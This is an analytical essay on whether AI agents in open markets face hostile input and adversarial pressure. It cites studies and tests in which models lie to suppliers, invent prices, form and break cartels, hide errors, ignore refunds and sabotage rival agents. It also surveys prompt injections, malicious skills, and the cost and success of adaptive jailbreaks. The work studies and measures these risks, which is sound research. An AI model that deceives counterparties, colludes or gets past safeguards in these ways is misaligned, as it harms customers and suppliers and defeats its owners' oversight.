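The large rise in disinformation on social media is relative to what the model wrote before training, so it does not mean that most posts were false. More importantly, the figures show that success and deception rose together, but not that deception caused the success. A trained model might win because it writes livelier pitches, and exaggerate more as a side effect.

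Repeating the training with an audience that can check every claim against the product's data sheet would test whether it was adversarial. It was if the false claims disappear from the trained model's pitches, because that would mean the model made them only when the audience could not catch them. If the claims stay, they were a by-product. El and Zou's result makes the adversarial reading likely, because a seller loses nothing by inventing a feature when the customer sees only the pitch. But populist rhetoric may win votes from people who like it, in which case it does not exploit a failure in their judgment.

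The experiment is even more troubling than an attack that somebody orders. The developer asked for both sales and honesty, but got a model that sold more and was less honest. An owner who later deploys such a model to sell chairs might not know that it had learned to mislead.

### Copying what worked

The sellers in the chair example trained nothing and only reused the messages that sold, but this too can amount to adversarial optimization.

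Suppose a plain pitch sells to 2% of buying agents and a misleading one sells to 3%. At first, one pitch in a hundred is misleading. In each round, sellers copy pitches in proportion to their sales, so the ratio of misleading pitches to plain ones grows by half. After twelve rounds, 57% of pitches are misleading, and after twenty, 97% are. If buyers checked claims and the misleading pitch sold to only 1% of them, the ratio would halve each round and the misleading pitch would die out.

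El and Zou's training works in much the same way, but stores the result in the model's weights. A single agent that keeps notes can also copy itself. When Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments by mistake while running a simulated vending machine, it wrote in its notes a policy of hiding them, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Agents may also learn a trick by watching a teammate get away with it.

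The growth from 1% to 97% assumes that sellers can tell which pitch is better, but most can't. If a seller sends each pitch to a hundred agents, the plain pitch will make two sales on average and the better one three. About four times in ten, the plain pitch will do at least as well. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the seller would have to send each pitch about 3,800 times. A small shop that copies its best-selling pitches is therefore mostly copying the ones that got lucky. A large platform, or a supplier of sales software that pools results from many shops, has enough traffic to detect the difference.

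Severe weaknesses take far less traffic to find. A hidden instruction that works on half of all buying agents has a 98% chance of bringing at least three sales in a dozen tries, while a plain pitch has about a 1 in 700 chance. Blind copying should therefore expose the worst flaws first, and even small sellers could spread the instructions that exploit them. This is a calculation of how copying could work, and field data are scarce.

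### Vending machines in competition

The longest record of agents competing for money comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on long business tasks. In its Vending-Bench tests, a model starts with $500, runs a vending machine for a year in simulation, and is told to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, send payments and trade.

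Lying to suppliers is the most persistent misconduct. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price.

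These quotes clearly meet the counterfactual test, because Opus 5.5 would have had no reason to invent a price if the supplier could have seen its invoices. Both lies came from solo runs, in which the model had no rivals. Dealing with the supplier was enough to prompt them, because a lower price for the model meant a lower margin for the supplier and nothing in the simulation punished lying.

Price cartels are a different kind of harm, because the agents cheat customers while cooperating with one another. A seller that proposes a price floor and keeps to it does not make its rivals fail. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. When Anthropic put three to eight agents into a pricing game with a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the private channel, they used the public listings to match one another's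 prices to the penny.

An agent can also propose an agreement that it means to break. In a July 2026 game, every model was buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of the same account, adds that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol because it considered the move competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a fine or disqualification. Management sent the same noncommittal reply to every message and took no action.

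Opus 5 looked worse in the rest of the July games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that, by Andon's count, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 recognized at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved toward similar arrangements. Over six Arena games, it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while Sol paid $655.

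Sol nevertheless won. TechFeed gives the final balances as about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. (TechRepublic attaches a record balance of $11,182 to this contest, but the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists that figure as Opus 5's average when it ran alone.) The model that refunded customers and broke fewer agreements therefore came first, which is weak evidence against the idea that competition forces agents to cheat. It is weak partly because the refunds came to only about $109 a game, or 1.5% of Sol's final balance. Refusing a refund is also not adversarial optimization, since the model sends nothing that it has selected to make the customer fail.

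Dishonesty and profit are only loosely linked across all of Andon Labs' tests. GPT-6 Astra has the highest solo score, $15,515, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and made $14,428, while Opus 5.5 also lied and made only $9,235. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, though a change Anthropic made to its training may explain part of the drop.

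Anthropic's models show no steady trend either. According to the blog Claude World, Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut after falsely telling one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought exclusively from it. Opus 4.8 largely stopped using such tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that they returned in Fable 5, which told a supplier about a made-up cheaper quote from a rival and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. Opus 5.5 considered joining cartels about thirty times and refused every time, but it kept inventing quotes.

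Bluffing in poker isn't considered dishonest because all the players have agreed to a game that allows it. The instruction to do whatever it takes suggests that the simulation was a similar game, which could excuse the models' conduct, but the models had no indication that their suppliers had agreed to play one. A stronger reason for doubt is that newer models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Their conduct may then reflect what they expect the test to reward, and they might treat a real supplier better or worse.

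### A market of colleagues

Project Deal is a natural comparison because the goods were real and the agents bargained without human help. Anthropic gave each of 69 employees an agent. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents listed more than 500 items and agreed on deals worth just over $4,000. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the scores averaged about 4. Anthropic's account describes agents inventing details and one agent buying a man the same snowboard he already owned, but no campaign of deception.

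Anthropic acknowledged that it had not made the market especially competitive or adversarial. An agent that cheated for its owner would have done the owner a disservice, because the median item cost only $12 and the owners would later meet to hand over the goods. One owner had asked Claude to be nice because the others were coworkers.

People's satisfaction with their agents' deals is also weak evidence that nobody exploited those agents. Anthropic secretly ran extra versions of the market in which some agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, and the rest used Opus 4.5. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents used Opus. Yet participants rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them, which suggests that people can't tell when their agent has lost them about $5.

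It is less clear whether the Opus sellers exploited the Haiku buyers. An Opus seller may have opened at the same price with every buyer and found that Haiku gave in sooner. In that case, Haiku's weakness affected the outcome but not what the seller said, so the seller was not optimizing against Haiku. If the seller noticed that a particular buyer gave in easily and raised its demands in response, it was optimizing against that buyer. The published averages are consistent with both explanations.

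### Two hard cases

Trying many pitches is normal sales practice, but it becomes adversarial when it selects for false claims that buyers cannot check. Suppose a sales agent tries three pitches on buying agents. A plain pitch sells to 2% of them, one that puts the delivery date first sells to 2.6%, and one that invents a shortage sells to 3%. The agent keeps the invented shortage. Now suppose buyers could check the stock, and the invented shortage sold to only 1.2% while the other two rates stayed the same. The agent would then keep the delivery-date pitch, which is harmless, even though its procedure and aim had not changed.

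This result seems right, though it is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to police sellers by looking at their methods. A platform could run the comparison by giving a random sample of buying agents a tool to check claims. Pitches that do much worse with those agents than with the rest probably succeed because agents make mistakes.

Some exploitation involves no false statement. In *Magentic Marketplace*, buying agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made speed ten to thirty times as valuable to a seller as quality. A restaurant that notices this and spends its money on faster replies instead of better food is selecting for the buyer's failure to compare. That meets the test, although nobody would block the restaurant's messages as malicious. But it undermines only the buyer's judgment about quality, and the buyer still keeps to its spending limit and refuses to obey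 strangers. Evidence that sellers exploit buyers' biases therefore supports only a mild form of the premise of pressure. The conclusion about safeguards also requires that sellers gain from breaking the safeguards themselves.

The other hard case is an agent that mistakes a colleague for an attacker. In Anthropic's three-language experiment, the first interference was probably often innocent. An agent that installs its own version of a program and shuts down the old one is doing its job, and would do the same if no other agent were there. The agent whose work was lost assumes malice and writes a kill script with a misleading name. That script is adversarial, whatever its author believed. When the first agent finds the script, it has good evidence of an attacker and retaliates, so the second agent's mistaken belief that the first was hostile becomes true.

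Suspicion does not always lead to attack, however. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a later Andon test, says that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the vending simulation and remembered the paper about it. The model thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a setup and customers' complaints were test questions, and it doubted that its trading partners were real. It then placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. Its suspicion was partly right, since the test's description warns that suppliers may cheat or go out of business. Fable 5.2 became timid rather than aggressive, perhaps because it could gain little by attacking a supplier. The agents in the language experiment shared a machine, and attacking first could win them the whole contest.

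### Where pressure arises

No experiment has varied all these circumstances one at a time, so we can only infer what produces pressure by comparing very different settings. The evidence is strongest for conflicting goals. In the three-language experiment, agents resorted to sabotage under ordinary instructions, with no money involved and no request to win. The only unusual features were incompatible tasks and control of a shared machine. In a sale, the conflict is partial because both sides want a deal but disagree about the price. That may be why Andon's models lied to suppliers about prices but kept trading with them.

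Weak enforcement makes attacks less risky. TechRepublic reports that in one July run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because it saw no clear penalty. Anthropic says more generally that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to." People would cheat more in such a market too, but an agent that exists for a single negotiation has even less reason to fear losing future customers, unless its owner is held responsible for what it did.

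When instructions mention only profit, the agent has to set its own limits, and not all models do. In the Arena, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 received the same kind of instructions but faced different rivals. One joined cartels in every game, and the other never did. Explicit limits help. In research on AI managers cited by TechRepublic, a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation in every model tested.

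Competition alone does not necessarily produce much pressure. Andon Labs notes that GPT-5.5 cited accurate prices in the Arena and still made more money than Opus 4.7, which invented quotes. Using one trusted model on every side offers no protection, since the agents in the language experiment were copies of one another. Greater capability seems to affect how quickly an agent can win a fight more reliably than whether it starts one.

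Much of this pressure is avoidable, because owners can write better instructions and platforms can punish lies. Pressure from training or copying is harder to remove, because it can produce behavior that the instructions don't address and sometimes behavior they forbid. El and Zou instructed their models to tell the truth, but training them on what won over the audience made them less truthful.

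## How often agents meet hostile input

Sellers may have good reason to mislead the chair-buying agent, but their messages can't mislead it unless it reads them. The expected number of hostile inputs that an agent reads in a given period is

H = V × u × h,

where V is the number of items it reads, u is the share of those items that come from sources outside its developer's and principal's control, and h is the share of those outside items that are hostile. The formula treats everything from controlled sources as safe. This is a little generous, since a colleague may paste in a stranger's text without checking it.

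The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Closed company system | Open marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Items read per month (V) | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Share from uncontrolled sources (u) | 0.5% | 90% |
| Hostile share of those (h) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Hostile inputs per month (H) | 0.02 | 90 |

The company agent would meet a hostile input about once every four years, and the marketplace agent three times a day. The marketplace agent reads half as much, but its u is 180 times higher and its h is 50 times higher. Its owner can lower u by choosing where the agent works, while h depends mostly on what other people do.

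We can call hostile input routine for an agent if H is at least 1 for a month of ordinary work. A month is an arbitrary period, but the choice rarely matters when deployments differ by a factor of thousands.

V counts only what the agent reads. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports tests in which agents read a planted prompt injection in 53.4% of runs. The rate was 40% for Qwen3 235B and 63% for GPT-5.6 terra, so an agent that looks around more thoroughly may meet more attacks.

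Lists of known attacks are a poor guide to how often agents meet hostile input. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures, says its counts cannot show how common such failures are, because they depend on who publishes, and people seldom report the controls that held. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that the security nonprofit OWASP still ranks prompt injection as the most dangerous threat to language models, despite the small number of known incidents. That small number could mean that attacks are rare, or that they are frequent but mostly fail or go unreported.

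### What agents could read on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-like discussion site whose members are AI agents. For *When Agents Talk* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts that about 39,500 accounts published there between January 28 and February 13, 2026. It classed 18.28% of the posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious.

A language model first marked each post as benign or not, then sorted the 41,793 that weren't into three groups, putting any post that fit more than one into the most serious of them. Experts checked about 400 posts and adjusted the model's instructions, and a cybersecurity specialist reviewed the posts the model had flagged as malicious.

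| Group | Posts | Share of all posts | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 29,449 | 12.88% | Excessive flattery, appeals to fear, demands for obedience |
| Toxic | 8,453 | 3.70% | Insults, harassment, hate speech |
| Malicious | 3,378 | 1.48% | Scams, theft of credentials, harmful commands |
| No group assigned | 513 | 0.22% | |

Manipulative posts make up 70% of the harmful total, so the headline figure mostly measures pushy rhetoric. The experts also disagreed with the model most often about these posts, and 10a Labs warns that the category may be too broad. An insult or an appeal to fear is not necessarily a hostile input, and a classifier that has only the text can't determine whether it is.

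The malicious posts are closer to adversarial attacks. One offered free access to Claude Opus 4.5 through an unknown server, whose operator could then have read everything the agent sent. Another invited agents to join a "hospital" with a single command that would have run a stranger's code on their owners' computers. A third, titled "My human shares API keys all the time?!", asked other agents for their API keys, which work like passwords for software services. But the malicious posts were a mixed group, and their second-largest cluster was misinformation about the collapse of civilization.

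An agent that read 100 of these posts at random each day would meet about 1.5 malicious ones a day, or 44 a month. If only a tenth of them were aimed at agents' safeguards, H would still be above 4. The agent couldn't have avoided them by keeping to mainstream discussions, because harmful posts also appeared in those about trading, agent tools and automation.

These figures describe what was available for agents to read. 10a Labs did not measure how many agents obeyed a harmful post or how much harm this did to their owners. It also classified only posts, leaving out comments. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted 19 million comments and about 4 million posts on Moltbook.

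The sample also comes from a chaotic opening period. On January 31, two accounts, probably run by one person, published 7,179 posts, nearly 5,000 of them in one minute. If the classifier put all of these posts in the harmful groups, they made up about a sixth of the harmful posts, and the harmful share without them would be 15.6%.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) gives a similar figure, but it is the share of posts (18.4% of 39,026) with wording that could prompt another agent to act. That would include an honest guide to installing a program, so the figure is not independent confirmation.

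It is also unclear how much of the harmful material came from agents' ordinary work, because people can post through agent accounts and the agents follow personality files that their owners wrote. Moltbook is therefore better evidence for the exposure premise than for the pressure premise.

Hostile material seems to be rarer in other open channels. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned about 134,000 skills from three public marketplaces and confirmed 131 as malicious, about 1 in 1,000. They set their scanner to flag only clear cases, so the true share is probably higher. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports 157 among 98,380, about 1 in 630. At these rates, an agent that installed ten random skills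 a month would get a malicious one every five to nine years on average, although that skill could act with all the privileges of the agent's owner. On the open web, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found injected instructions on about eight pages per million. But agents don't meet such pages at random, since the attackers described by Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, first pushed their pages up the search results.

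### Who governs the other agent

In August 2026, Australia's industry department published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). Its framework sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organization runs every agent and can change or stop any of them, as with a company's internal IT helpdesk. Under federated governance, several organizations put their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, as sellers with pricing agents do on Amazon. In an open environment, no authority sets rules for everyone. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, operates in an open environment when it checks its owner in for a flight or deals with a company's customer service system.

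Reid and colleagues advise anyone who deploys an agent in an open environment to assume that any counterparty may be adversarial, however cooperative it seems at first. The deployer can't be sure whose agent it is dealing with, what that agent wants, whether someone has tampered with it, or even whether it is an AI. Nobody vouches for the counterparty, and no operator can contain the damage it causes. Agents are also poor at recognizing adversaries. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on Werewolf, a party game in which players try to find the deceivers among them. The deceiving agents won 70% of games, whereas the two sides win about equally often when competent humans play.

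A record of good behavior is weaker evidence of honesty if cheats can be patient. Suppose that 1% of sellers are cheats, and that each cheat defrauds its customers in half of its deals. After ten honest deals, the chance that a seller is a cheat falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000. But if the cheats instead behave honestly in ten small deals to win one large order, the buyer sees ten honest deals from every seller, and the chance stays at 1 in 100.

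A seller can also fake its record, or abandon a bad one by returning under a new name. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities that vouch for one another. Moltbook had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners, or nearly 90 agents for each. Testing a counterparty beforehand doesn't solve the problem, because an agent may behave well in the test and deceive later, when it has more to gain.

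A deployer can follow this advice without knowing h. It would be sensible if half of all counterparties were hostile, but also if only one in 10,000 were and a single loss could ruin the firm. The advice alone therefore can't show that attacks are routine.

### Spam and spoofing

Email shows that people can keep using a network even when much of its traffic is unwanted. The security company Kaspersky (2026) found that 44.99% of email worldwide was spam in 2025. Its figure for 2015 was more than 55%, according to the World Economic Forum's *Where does the world's spam come from?* (2016). Both figures come from one company's monitoring, and some spam is advertising that deceives nobody. Even so, mailboxes have routinely received hostile input for a long time.

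The closest equivalent in automated trading is spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel. A trader who wants to buy at a low price places large orders to sell. Other traders' programs treat these as evidence that the price is about to fall and lower their own prices. The trader then buys from them and cancels the sell orders. This is clearly adversarial optimization, because the false orders are useful only if they mislead other programs. The share of orders that are spoofs is hard to estimate because honest traders also cancel many orders, and what makes an order a spoof is the trader's intent.

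Both practices continue, but both networks remain usable. Email providers check whether a message came from the domain it names, and they track how each domain behaves. Google and Yahoo have required large senders to authenticate their mail since 2024. Filters then remove most of the remaining spam. If someone is sent 100 emails a day and 45 are spam, a filter that stops 99.9% of spam lets through about one spam email every three weeks.

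Financial markets rely more on identity and law. Orders reach an exchange through firms it can identify, and the exchange records who placed and canceled each one. The United States banned spoofing by name in 2010, and JPMorgan agreed in 2020 to pay $920 million to settle spoofing charges.

### Whether the same remedies would work for agents

Identity is the weakest part of open agent networks. Reid and colleagues report that technical standards for agent credentials exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials and nobody can compel agents to carry them. Payment companies have made more progress. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made a purchase. A credential holder can still be dishonest, just as a spammer can authenticate their own domain. But tying credentials to verified owners makes it harder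 for a cheat to start again under a new name.

Filtering has had some success. Platforms removed all 157 malicious skills described in *Do Not Mention This to the User* after researchers reported them. One operator accounted for 54.1% of the activity, so blocking a few accounts can remove much of it.

But hostile material is often rare and resembles honest material. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of the honest skills Etteib and colleagues examined would have raised about ten false alarms for each of the 131 malicious skills they confirmed. Of those 131, 82 posed as harmless, and most of the 82 evaded existing scanners. Many defenses also separate instructions from data, which doesn't help with skills because they are supposed to contain instructions. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection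 isn't a problem one can "solve" and then move on from. Misleading sales pitches are probably even harder to filter, since filtering them requires checking which claims are true.

Fees work best against attacks that are profitable only in bulk. A spammer who earns $100 from every ten million messages would lose money if each message cost more than a thousandth of a cent. But at a cent per post, the two busiest accounts on Moltbook would have paid only about $72 for all 7,179 of their posts. A seller who makes $80 on a chair would hardly notice a one-cent fee, and honest sellers would have to pay it too.

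The law can hold an agent's owner liable, but liability can't deter the agent itself. Reid and colleagues also note that some harms result from many individually reasonable actions, so no single participant is clearly at fault. Spoofing law is also a limited model because it depends on intent. A seller whose software kept a misleading pitch only because it sold well may not have intended to mislead anyone. A law could instead hold owners responsible for whatever their agents send, but this would work only against owners a court can identify and reach.

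### Where the premise holds now

Most business agents do not yet work in open environments. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found mainly internal agents, whose output people or tests could check, and customer-facing agents with narrow tasks and strict limits. Companies rarely connected agents to one another by design. The internal agents are mostly not exposed to hostile input, although it can still reach them through supplier emails and outside code.

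Customer service agents read a great deal from strangers, so u is high, but most of those strangers are probably still people. A growing share are consumers' agents, which may not identify themselves. Agents also increasingly use tools that other agents wrote. Reid and colleagues cite a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the share of MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. AI-written tools aren't necessarily hostile, but the increase shows how quickly agents are becoming a source of other agents' input.

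Agents that read open forums such as Moltbook already meet hostile input routinely. The same is probably true of personal agents that deal with unknown counterparties across the web and of buying agents in markets that admit any seller, though there is much less evidence for these. In federated markets, the operator can expel sellers that plant prompt injections, but misleading claims are harder to police, so agents' exposure depends heavily on how well the operator enforces its rules.

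The developer of a general-purpose model has to consider the combined exposure of all the agents that run on it. If a million agents each receive an average of only 0.02 hostile inputs a month, the model receives 20,000 a month. The developer trains the same safeguards for all these agents, usually without knowing which ones their owners will send into an open market.

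## What a determined search finds

The premise of reach, that selection finds failures ordinary use would not, held for the Go programs, but the attacker there could practice without limit against a frozen copy of its target. Whether the premise seems to hold for language models depends heavily on how hard testers look for failures.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed set of attacks against a model and counts how many succeed. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises its attacks after seeing the model's responses. An adaptive attacker can start with the fixed set and continue from there, so a static test gives at best a lower limit on what that attacker could do. A static score can also improve without the model becoming much safer. Developers can read the published attacks, and a model that has learned to recognize them will score well even if it has learned nothing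 about attacks in general.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defenses against prompt injections and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse). The designers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, it rose from 2% to 96%.

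The table gives some of the results on simulated office tasks, for two models that were current at the time. Spotlighting marks the trusted text. PromptGuard and PIGuard are filters that screen what the agent reads. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the actions from the two runs. The adaptive attacker had up to 800 tries at each task.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
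|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static test used a single stock attack, so a larger fixed collection would probably have found more weaknesses. That attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, which got a perfect score with every defense and with none, so the static scores couldn't help anyone choose a defense for that model. When the adaptive search succeeded, it was usually quick. The median number of tries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across all the models and defenses. PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its legitimate tasks with it on, down from 74%.

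Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any outside material, because on most of the test tasks outside text could not have changed what the agent did, and so their attacks could not have worked. These designs suit only some jobs, though, and would not suit an agent that has to choose a chair from sellers' descriptions.

### New wording and feedback

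Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which are much stronger models, and later added Fable 5.1. An automated attacker tried to get answers to 7,826 harmful requests, on subjects from malware to copyright infringement. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

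| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates, six per request | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One newly written persuasive version, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The top and bottom rows are not quite comparable, because the top row counts single prompts and the bottom row counts whole searches. Even if each of the 80 template successes against Opus 4.8 was on a different request, the templates got through on only 1.0% of requests, compared with 8.5% for the search. On the same assumption, the figures for Fable 5 are 0.2% and 5.0%. Adaptive search was therefore at least eight times as effective as the templates against Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as effective against Fable 5. These gaps are large, but smaller than the raw rates suggest.

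The middle row is the most useful for thinking about markets. That attacker never sees a response, so it can't adapt, but it writes new wording each time, as a seller's agent constantly does even if it learns nothing from its customers. It did far better than the templates against Opus 4.8, and almost as well as the full search against Fable 5.1. More than half of the search's successes against the two Fable models also came in its first round, when it had little or no feedback. Static tests thus seem to understate the danger, both because real opponents learn from responses and because they write things the developer has never seen.

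A static score for single messages also does not show how well a model resists attacks in a longer conversation. Cisco tested 15 models both ways, and the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% in longer conversations. Some other models resisted attacks better in conversation, so there is no general way to convert one rate into the other. An agent that negotiates over several messages needs to be tested over several messages.

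Developers don't all publish the same kind of test, either. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gave one figure for prompt injection, based on known attacks, while Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in four settings with an adaptive attacker. A reader comparing the two reports could easily mistake the model that faced the harder test for the weaker one.

### What a break costs

Yes-or-no verdicts hide most of the progress that developers have made. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute could still jailbreak every leading system, but that the time it took to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. A verdict of "held" may only mean that the testers stopped early. The price of a successful attack shows how much harder a model has become to break, and can be compared with what an attacker stands to gain.

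Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with the AI security nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated such prices for four leading models in July 2026 in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They assembled 1,000 random combinations of 67 building blocks, most of which were adapted from public sources, and an experienced tester designed 500 more combinations. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas (chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks). Someone who has a universal jailbreak can reuse it for new requests instead of searching again each time.

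| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations worked, compared with 6% of the random ones. But the expert mostly found more ways to exploit the same weak areas. Random search had already ranked the areas in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. An unskilled search can therefore show where a model is weak, even if it badly underestimates how weak.

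The low prices are approximate. FAR.AI got them by dividing its total spending by the number of jailbreaks it found, and many of those may be variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues also modeled an attacker who needs just one jailbreak and has to check that it is reliable. Depending on the area, that attacker would pay $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, except in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every change of assumptions they tried. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that the figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools and are not market prices.

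The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If the two stronger models have a universal jailbreak of this kind, an attacker using the same method would probably have to spend at least that much to find it. The test was also static. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, though they noted that these can be especially effective against the most robust models. Franco's adaptive search succeeded against Fable 5 on 5% of requests. The two results are compatible because Franco counted single successes across a wide range of harms, whereas FAR.AI looked for one attack that worked on most requests about weapons or hacking.

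Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against newer models. In November 2026, the chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For requests about biological weapons, it was 2.9% and 6.2%, respectively. In a public contest that month, the rate still varied widely between models, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

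These rates per attempt do not show what an attempt cost, but prize money gives a crude estimate. In a 2025 contest, Gray Swan (2025) paid out $171,800 and participants produced 62,000 breaks, or $2.77 per break. In another contest, which included shopping agents among its targets and required the agent to hide the attack from its user, Gray Swan received 8,648 successful attacks for $40,000 in prizes, or $4.63 each. Both figures surely understate the cost of a successful attack, because most participants were in effect unpaid.

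### What a break is worth

If an attack costs C to find and each successful use brings in g, the attacker breaks even after C/g successful uses, ignoring the cost of sending it. For a seller, g might be $5, about what the stronger sellers gained from weaker buyers in Anthropic's office market, $40 on a chair, or $1,900 if the attack nearly exhausts a company card with a $2,000 limit.

| Cost of finding the attack | Uses needed at $5 each | At $40 | At $1,900 |
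|---|---|---|---|
| $58 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| $278 | 56 | 7 | 1 |
| $14,000 | 2,800 | 350 | 8 |

At the two lower prices, a medium-sized shop would recover its costs within days. At $14,000, a small shop would need to steal large sums or keep stealing small ones for a long time.

FAR.AI's prices are for getting weapons information out of a chatbot, and a chair seller has no use for that information. The price of making an agent overpay could be very different and is probably lower. Developers have worked hardest to guard against biological weapons and hacking, according to Timm and colleagues, and Davies found that a jailbreak for biological content took 5 hours, while one for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Nasr and colleagues' office tasks are closer to a buying agent's work. If each try cost ten cents, the median successful search against an undefended GPT-5 Mini would have cost $5.80,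 and a search that used all 800 tries would have cost $80.

An attacker also has to break even before somebody fixes the weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. A firm that loses $1,900 on chairs it didn't want will complain within the week, so the attack may stop working before it reaches eight victims. But a $5 overcharge may never be noticed, so an attack of that kind could stay in use for years.

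### What a crowd adds

Together, a thousand sellers who each make one attempt spend about as much as one seller who makes a thousand. But they finish much sooner, and none of them shows the suspicious pattern of repeated attempts.

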